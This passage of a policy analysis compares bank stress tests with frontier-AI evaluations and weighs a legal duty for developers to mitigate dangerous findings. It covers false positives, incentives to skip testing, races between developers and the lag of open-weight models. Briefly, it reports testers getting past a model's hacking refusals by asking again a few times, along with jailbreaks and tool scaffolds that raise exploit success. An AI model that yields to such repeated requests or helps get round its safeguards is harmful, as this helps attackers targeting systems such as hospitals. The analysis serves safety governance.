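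The 2026 test therefore went ahead without affecting requirements, although it was designed to set banks' capital buffers. It covered 32 banks and assumed 10% unemployment, a 30% fall in house prices and a 39% fall in commercial property prices. In June the Federal Reserve (2026) announced that all 32 had stayed above the minimum despite more than $708 billion in loan losses. Their combined capital ratio fell by 1.6 percentage points, less than in other recent tests. A bank with that result and dividends of 0.6% would have had a calculated buffer of 2.2%, so the 2.5% floor would have applied.

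The board voted six to one on 30 September to make the changes permanent (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). TNOnline's Brazilian news report *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* says that, under the two final rules, the Federal Reserve will invite comments each year on its scenarios and on material changes to its models. It will begin averaging results in 2028, so that the average includes only results from models that have been open to comment. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks instead of one, with only the more damaging one counting.

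The Federal Reserve expects the changes to cut year-to-year volatility by about half without materially changing the total capital banks need. Barr, who voted against them, warned that they would significantly weaken the test and make it less credible. Both may be right, since total capital could stay the same while individual requirements become less accurate. Public scrutiny should catch some errors in the models, but it also gives banks regular opportunities to argue for easier ones, and companies try harder to influence a test when its results are expensive for them.

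### What a similar rule for AI would lack

Bank regulators measure both the danger and the remedy in capital. If a recession would cost a bank 3.6 points of capital, another 3.6 points will cover the loss. AI evaluators have no common unit for the two. In the ransom example, the model solved 40 of 50 hacking challenges, and a verifier might get past its filter in two hours. Nobody knows how to combine those numbers into an amount of risk, or how to compare that amount with the risk from a model that helps with biology. The acceptance criteria that companies write under the European AI Act don't solve this, because each company chooses its own.

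AI developers also don't know how strong each mitigation needs to be. If a new model solves 45 challenges instead of 40, a regulator can't calculate how many more hours a filter must withstand attack to return the risk to its previous level. Bank regulators can at least use records of loan losses going back to the 1920s to estimate the effects of a severe recession. Attackers may also change their methods in response to a new safeguard, whereas a recession doesn't adapt to a bank's defences.

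Capital also has the advantage of absorbing losses from any source. A bank that raises money because of a projected housing crash can use the same money to survive a wave of corporate bankruptcies that its regulator did not foresee. Most AI safeguards are more specialised. A filter that blocks attack code does not stop a model from helping with a pathogen, so evaluators have to identify the right danger as well as measure it. Restricting access to a model is more like holding capital, because it protects against a wider range of misuse.

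A regulator could still set graduated consequences for AI without a common unit. For example, it could require monitoring if testers need weeks to bypass a safeguard, vetted access if they need days, and a delayed release if they need only hours. The developer would know the consequences in advance. But the regulator would choose those steps by judgement, whereas the bank's 4.2% follows from the losses projected in the test.

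## The argument for a mitigation duty and the objections to it

Bank regulators can calculate roughly how much capital a bank needs after a bad test result. Anyone who imposed a mitigation duty on AI developers would know much less about both the danger and the remedy. The argument for imposing one anyway runs as follows:

1. A finding protects people only if it changes what someone does.
2. Developers don't bear all the harm that their models can cause, so some will leave a risk in place even when reducing it would be worth the cost.
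3. Useful mitigations exist.
4. Acting on a finding should therefore not be optional.

Few people would dispute that a finding has to change somebody's behaviour to achieve anything. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, points out that even an accurate evaluation achieves nothing if other priorities override it. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, goes further in discussing reporting duties, claiming that even an instant report changes nothing unless somebody has the power to pause. That claim is too strong, because a hospital that reads about a finding can disconnect its old machines, and a customer can choose another supplier. The need to change somebody's behaviour therefore supports a duty on developers only if these other people can't do enough by themselves.

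The three premises are also not enough to establish the conclusion. A duty could impose burdens that outweigh the harm it prevents, or make developers behave worse, for example by giving them a reason not to test.

### Who pays for the harm

If the gang in the ransom example uses a model to shut down a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the damage, though they may never have bought anything from the developer. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) questions whether the three usual incentives to make products safe (market forces, liability law and regulation) are strong enough for AI. Customers can't judge the safety of a complex model directly. They could wait to see which models fail, but by then the failures may have hurt people.

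Developers bear some of the harm. They can lose customers, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that they can face claims for damages. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. If courts applied that rule to AI and could enforce it fully, regulators would have less need to require mitigation. A developer that expected to pay $50 million in damages would install a $5 million filter without being ordered to, and would probably choose the filter better than an official could.

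Liability doesn't deter attacks that nobody can trace, and it can't fully cover the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a catastrophe would cost $500 billion and the developer has assets of $50 billion, its owners stand to lose only a tenth of the damage, so they have reason to spend less on prevention than the full damage would justify.

A record of a known danger can also be used against a company in court. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insuring AI agents, warns that companies trying to limit their liability sometimes rely on lawyers rather than safety engineers and suppress the results of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The report cites evidence of this from cyber insurance and argues that there is no reason to expect AI to be different.

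### When the finding is wrong

A duty that follows automatically from a finding will sometimes follow from a mistake. Suppose 10% of new models have a certain dangerous capability, and a test gives the right answer 90% of the time, both for models that have it and for models that don't. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Test finds the capability | Test does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
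| Capability present | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Capability absent | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Half of the 180 positive results are false, even though the test is 90% accurate. Harmless models outnumber dangerous ones nine to one, so a small error rate among the harmless models produces as many positives as a high detection rate among the dangerous ones.

The proportion changes as models improve. If half of all new models had the capability, the same test would give 450 true positives and 50 false ones, so 90% of positive results would be correct. But 50 of the 500 models that passed would be dangerous, compared with 10 of 820 before. As a capability becomes more common, the main concern therefore shifts from false alarms toward misses.

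A second test of the 180 models that tested positive would reduce the false positives. If it is as accurate as the first test and its errors are independent, 81 true positives and 9 false ones remain, so 90% of the models that test positive twice are dangerous. The second test also wrongly clears 9 more dangerous models. In practice, the errors may not be independent, because two tests built on the same hacking puzzles would share the same blind spots.

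Developers can take stronger measures as the evidence of danger grows. Suppose a dangerous model would do $100 million of damage on average if its developer released it without safeguards. After one positive result, the chance that the model is dangerous is 50%, so the expected damage is $50 million. A $10 million filter that prevents four-fifths of the damage would save $40 million on average. It is therefore worth installing at once, even though half the developers that install one won't have needed it. Cancelling the release at a cost of $70 million would be excessive. After a second positive result, the expected damage is $90 million, and cancelling would be justified if no cheaper measure worked. False positives are therefore a good argument against a rule with only one, severe consequence, but a weak argument against having any duty at all.

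The percentages above are illustrative and treat the two kinds of error as equally likely. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations are much better at showing that a capability is present than that it is absent. A model that fails a task may only need better tools. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. With tools from Google's Naptime project, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

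Some misses follow from how far a model has gone past the threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, place danger on a single scale and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate. If a model is a distance *d* past the threshold, and the tests have a constant sensitivity *r* over that stretch, the chance of detecting that it has crossed is:

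1 − e^(−*rd*)

With a sensitivity of 2, testers have an 18% chance of catching a model that is 0.1 units past the threshold and an 86% chance of catching one that is a full unit past it. The units are arbitrary, and the formula assumes that tests never give false alarms. But the formula still shows why a rule should trigger some way below the level that matters, as the European Code does with its safety margin, because testers will otherwise tend to miss models until they are well past that level.

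Barnett and Thiergart recommend conservative red lines. If a test showed that a model had crossed one, the developer would halt development and continue only after making a more principled case that the model was safe. They warn that companies will then face economic and political pressure to find a quick, incomplete fix, or to argue that the science is too immature to justify stopping. A duty only to mitigate would encourage quick fixes, so someone has to test the model again afterwards.

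Even a well-designed trigger covers only the dangers that testers look for. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared benchmarks with the risks that European rules cover and found none that tested the capabilities most relevant to losing control of a model. The British institute's simulated supply-chain attacks have since begun to fill part of that gap. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in testing, found no universal threshold in the evidence it reviewed and advises policymakers to use evidence about a model's behaviour and its developer's governance alongside capability thresholds. A company that hasn't triggered the mitigation duty may still be selling a dangerous model, so the duty can't be the only safety rule.

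### A reason not to test

A more serious objection is that developers can avoid a duty triggered by findings if they don't look for any. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) describes a similar problem among sellers who can test their products: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose". When disclosure is optional, buyers may suspect a silent seller of hiding a bad result, so the seller does better to test and publish. When sellers must publish every result, buyers may take silence to mean that there was no test, so a seller can use ignorance as an excuse.

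Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modelled firms that can pay to learn how much harm their products cause. A test is worth more to a firm that is allowed to withhold bad results, so more firms test when disclosure is voluntary. Mandatory disclosure makes better use of the information firms have but leads them to gather less of it. Either rule can be better for society, depending on which effect is larger. Under strict liability the two rules are equivalent in the basic model, because consumers who are sure of compensation don't need to know the risk.

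Both papers are about telling customers the truth. A mitigation duty can cost a developer much more than that, so it could discourage testing more strongly. An example shows how. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model has a dangerous capability. In millions of dollars:

- a test costs 2;
- having tested is worth 5, for instance because customers trust the company more;
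- mitigation costs 40;
- if the model is dangerous and goes out unmitigated, the developer itself loses 10.

Assume that the test is always right and that mitigation removes the whole risk. The developer compares its expected costs under three rules.

| Rule | Cost if it tests | Cost if it doesn't | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | 2 − 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 0 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | Tests, but releases a dangerous model unmitigated |
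| Mitigate after a finding | 2 − 5 + 0.3 × 40 = 9 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | Doesn't test, and releases the model unmitigated |
| Mitigate after a finding, or if there was no test | 2 − 5 + 0.3 × 40 = 9 | 40 | Tests, and mitigates if the model is dangerous |

With no duty, the developer finds the danger but doesn't mitigate it, because mitigation costs 40 and would save the developer only 10. A duty that applies only to findings is worse, because the developer doesn't test, so the public faces the same danger and nobody knows about it. The third rule removes the advantage of ignorance, so the developer both tests and mitigates.

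If the duty applies only to risks that a test has found, it deters testing by the developers most worried about their models, whose tests would be most useful. With these numbers, a developer that puts the chance of danger below 10% will still test, because it probably won't have to pay for mitigation. A developer that puts the chance above 10% will choose not to test.

Regulators could also change the developer's costs. The developer would test even under the duty on findings alone if preparing safeguards early, as Anthropic did before releasing Claude Opus 4, cut the cost of mitigation from 40 to less than 20. It would also test if courts raised its own loss from 10 to more than 30. With the original figures, mitigation costs 40 and saves the developer 10, so it is worth its cost to society only if the harm to other people exceeds 30. A duty that applied regardless of the size of that harm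 could force companies to spend heavily on small risks.

Some evidence suggests that people behave as the example predicts. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) summarises experiments in which one participant divides money with another. When the effect on the other person was uncertain, some participants used the uncertainty as an excuse to choose selfishly while still appearing fair. Edwards's disputed estimate for therapists suggests that a duty to warn can also keep information from reaching the people who need it. Neither shows how much an AI company would cut back its testing. A developer has other reasons to test, such as wanting to sell to banks and governments, and would struggle to explain to a court why it had stopped.

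A developer can undermine the remedy in the third row by running a bad test. If a test that never finds anything also costs 2 and earns the same 5 in trust, the developer's expected cost is 0, compared with 9 for an honest test. *GPS-Bench* identifies this problem in developers' own tests and recommends independent audits. But outside testers can be lenient too, and *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that companies may prefer testers who offer easier evaluations.

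Polinsky and Shavell accept that mandatory disclosure would clearly be better if the government could regulate testing perfectly, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so. American rules, for example, required manufacturers to test bicycle brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. An AI rule could leave similar gaps if it required hacking puzzles but allowed the developer to test without the tools that a gang would use.

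A workable duty therefore has to treat an inadequate test like a missing one. The European Code comes close to this by requiring an assessment before release, and the precautionary trigger in Anthropic's 2025 policy also came close. Under such a duty, developers of harmless models have to pay for good tests to avoid paying for mitigation. That would be unreasonable for a small company with a weak model, but the European and proposed federal rules cover only models trained with a great deal of computing power.

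### Publicity instead of a duty

If bad publicity were enough to make developers act, a disclosure duty would achieve as much as a mitigation duty, with less interference. The best-known evidence that publicity is enough comes from face analysis. In May 2017 researchers tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed whether a face was male or female. All of it was much less accurate for women with darker skin than for men with lighter skin. The researchers sent the results to the companies in December and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018.

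Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the first audit's test in August 2018 and added two companies. The table gives the percentage-point difference in error rates between the groups that each product served worst and best.

| Company | In the first audit? | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
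| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions within about seven months of receiving the results. Their error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by 5.7 to 8.3 points overall. But Amazon misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women.

The results suggest, but don't prove, that naming companies worked. Nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they might have been improving too. But the named companies acted quickly, and two of them referred to the audit when they announced their new versions.

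But face analysis was an unusually favourable case. Fixing the software made it more accurate, which customers were paying for. Mitigating a dangerous capability often makes a model slower, more expensive or less useful, as Anthropic's filters do for biologists. The auditors could also test the software as ordinary customers, whereas outsiders need the developer's help to find out what a frontier model can do without its safeguards. And some findings are dangerous to publish in full because the details would show an attacker what to try.

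More recent evidence about AI developers is less encouraging. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could find of twelve developers' safety policies and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. He also checked whether readers could have learned what had changed from the developer's own account of each revision.

Of the 306 commitments that changed materially between versions, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Where developers had published an account of their changes, it did not clearly identify 64% of the material ones, and it did not mention 30% even in general terms. Developers failed to clearly identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

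Language models did most of the classification in Zhu's study, and he alone checked it. The models often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly, so the 64% is less certain than the 30%. The pattern still matters for publicity, because companies face little pressure over changes that readers don't notice. Zhu found no sign that companies announced more of their changes after California's SB 53 began requiring developers to justify material ones, although he had only three revisions from before the requirement and five from after it. He proposes that developers list every material change and its direction, which would be an easy improvement.

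Readers also need somewhere to take a complaint. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standard evaluation reports, observes that independent findings may go uninvestigated when there is no set process for reporting or handling them. Publicity, like the British institute's private reports, is least reliable when mitigation would cost the developer a lot, and a duty is meant for those cases.

### Careless rivals

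If a developer mitigates but its rivals don't, it loses customers, and the gang uses another company's model. Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause largely because of this problem. Bova and colleagues report that in earlier mathematical models of AI races, companies typically compete by sacrificing safety, under a wide range of assumptions.

The example from the testing problem shows why. The developer now knows that its model is dangerous, so it expects to lose 10 if it releases the model without mitigations. Suppose mitigation costs it 40 if it acts alone, mostly in lost customers, but only 8 if all its rivals do the same. The developer would rather that everyone mitigated, since 8 is less than 10, but it won't mitigate alone, since 40 is more than 10.

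A developer could promise to mitigate if its rivals do. It gives up little if they refuse, and companies in different countries can make such promises without a treaty. But each company must know what the others are doing, and companies keep their safeguards partly secret. If there are five rivals, and each has an independent 90% chance of convincing the developer that it is complying, the chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. In the other 41% of cases the promise lapses, even though every rival may be complying. Once one company drops out, the others have grounds to do the same.

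A law that binds every developer is more durable, because if one company breaks it, the regulator can punish that company and the rest still have to comply. A regulator can also see confidential evidence that rivals would not show one another. Mitigation still has costs under such a law, but developers lose less business to less careful companies. A developer might therefore sincerely ask for a rule that it would not follow alone, as OpenAI did in November.

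No law binds every developer in the world. *GPS-Bench* notes that a company can move a training run abroad, where a domestic reporting duty doesn't apply. Legislators can partly address this by regulating sales as well as training, as the EU does. A company that trains its model elsewhere must still comply if it wants European customers. But these rules don't cover a developer that never sells in Europe, or a gang that downloads a model from a foreign website.

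A safeguard on the most capable model is useful even if weaker models don't have one, because a gang that has to use a weaker model can attack fewer targets. How useful it is depends on how much weaker the other models are.

### When no remedy exists

The claim that useful mitigations exist is weakest for open-weight models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British institute AISI in July 2026, explains that a developer that releases a model's weights can no longer monitor use, ban a customer, improve a filter or withdraw the model. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users can often reverse that training. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

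Before release, the developer can still remedy the risk completely by keeping the weights private, but this would forgo the benefits of open-weight models. These models let a hospital process records without sending them to another company, and they allow safety research that needs access to a model's internal workings. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) therefore recommends controlling specific high-risk capabilities instead of whole models. This may be easier for biology than for hacking, because the ability to find flaws in software is hard to separate from the ability to understand it.

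Once people have downloaded a dangerous model, a duty on its developer can do little. An earlier finding that a closed model could already do the same things may then be more useful. The institute calls the time between the closed model and the downloadable one a "preparation time", because defenders can use it to repair their systems before attackers get the capability without safeguards.

To measure the interval, the institute looked for closed models that performed about as well as the leading open-weight ones. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute concluded that open-weight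 models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

The time that defenders actually get also depends on when they hear about the finding.

| When defenders learn of the finding | Time until a comparable open-weight model |
|---|---|
| One month before the closed model's release | 5 to 8 months |
| On the day of release | 4 to 7 months |
| Three months after release | 1 to 4 months |

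The last row is close to what happened with GPT-6 Astra, because the institute published its Zero Energy results almost three months after OpenAI began releasing the model. OpenAI's warning in August gave defenders some earlier notice, but not of this result.

Four to seven months is long enough for a well-staffed company to search its own software with the closed model, repair what it finds and disconnect systems that don't need the internet. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected defenders this kind of early access to a closed model. The same period is probably too short for a public hospital to budget for, buy and install new equipment. With one month's notice, even a competent organisation may manage little beyond urgent repairs.

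The estimate may not hold for the newest models. The institute warned that it could not predict whether open-weight developers would match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. It tested only hacking, ran few long simulations, and probably slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to improve their performance. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, a later joint test with the institute's American counterpart found that the open-weight Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at writing attack code. The gap may therefore be wider for the hardest attacks than for ordinary ones. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block the work.

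The time defenders have to prepare also depends on how well the closed model is protected. If attackers can jailbreak it or steal its weights in the first week, they don't have to wait for a comparable open-weight model, and defenders get almost no time. Even if such a model is certain to follow, a mitigation duty on closed models is worth having because the developer's safeguards keep the capability from attackers in the months before it arrives.
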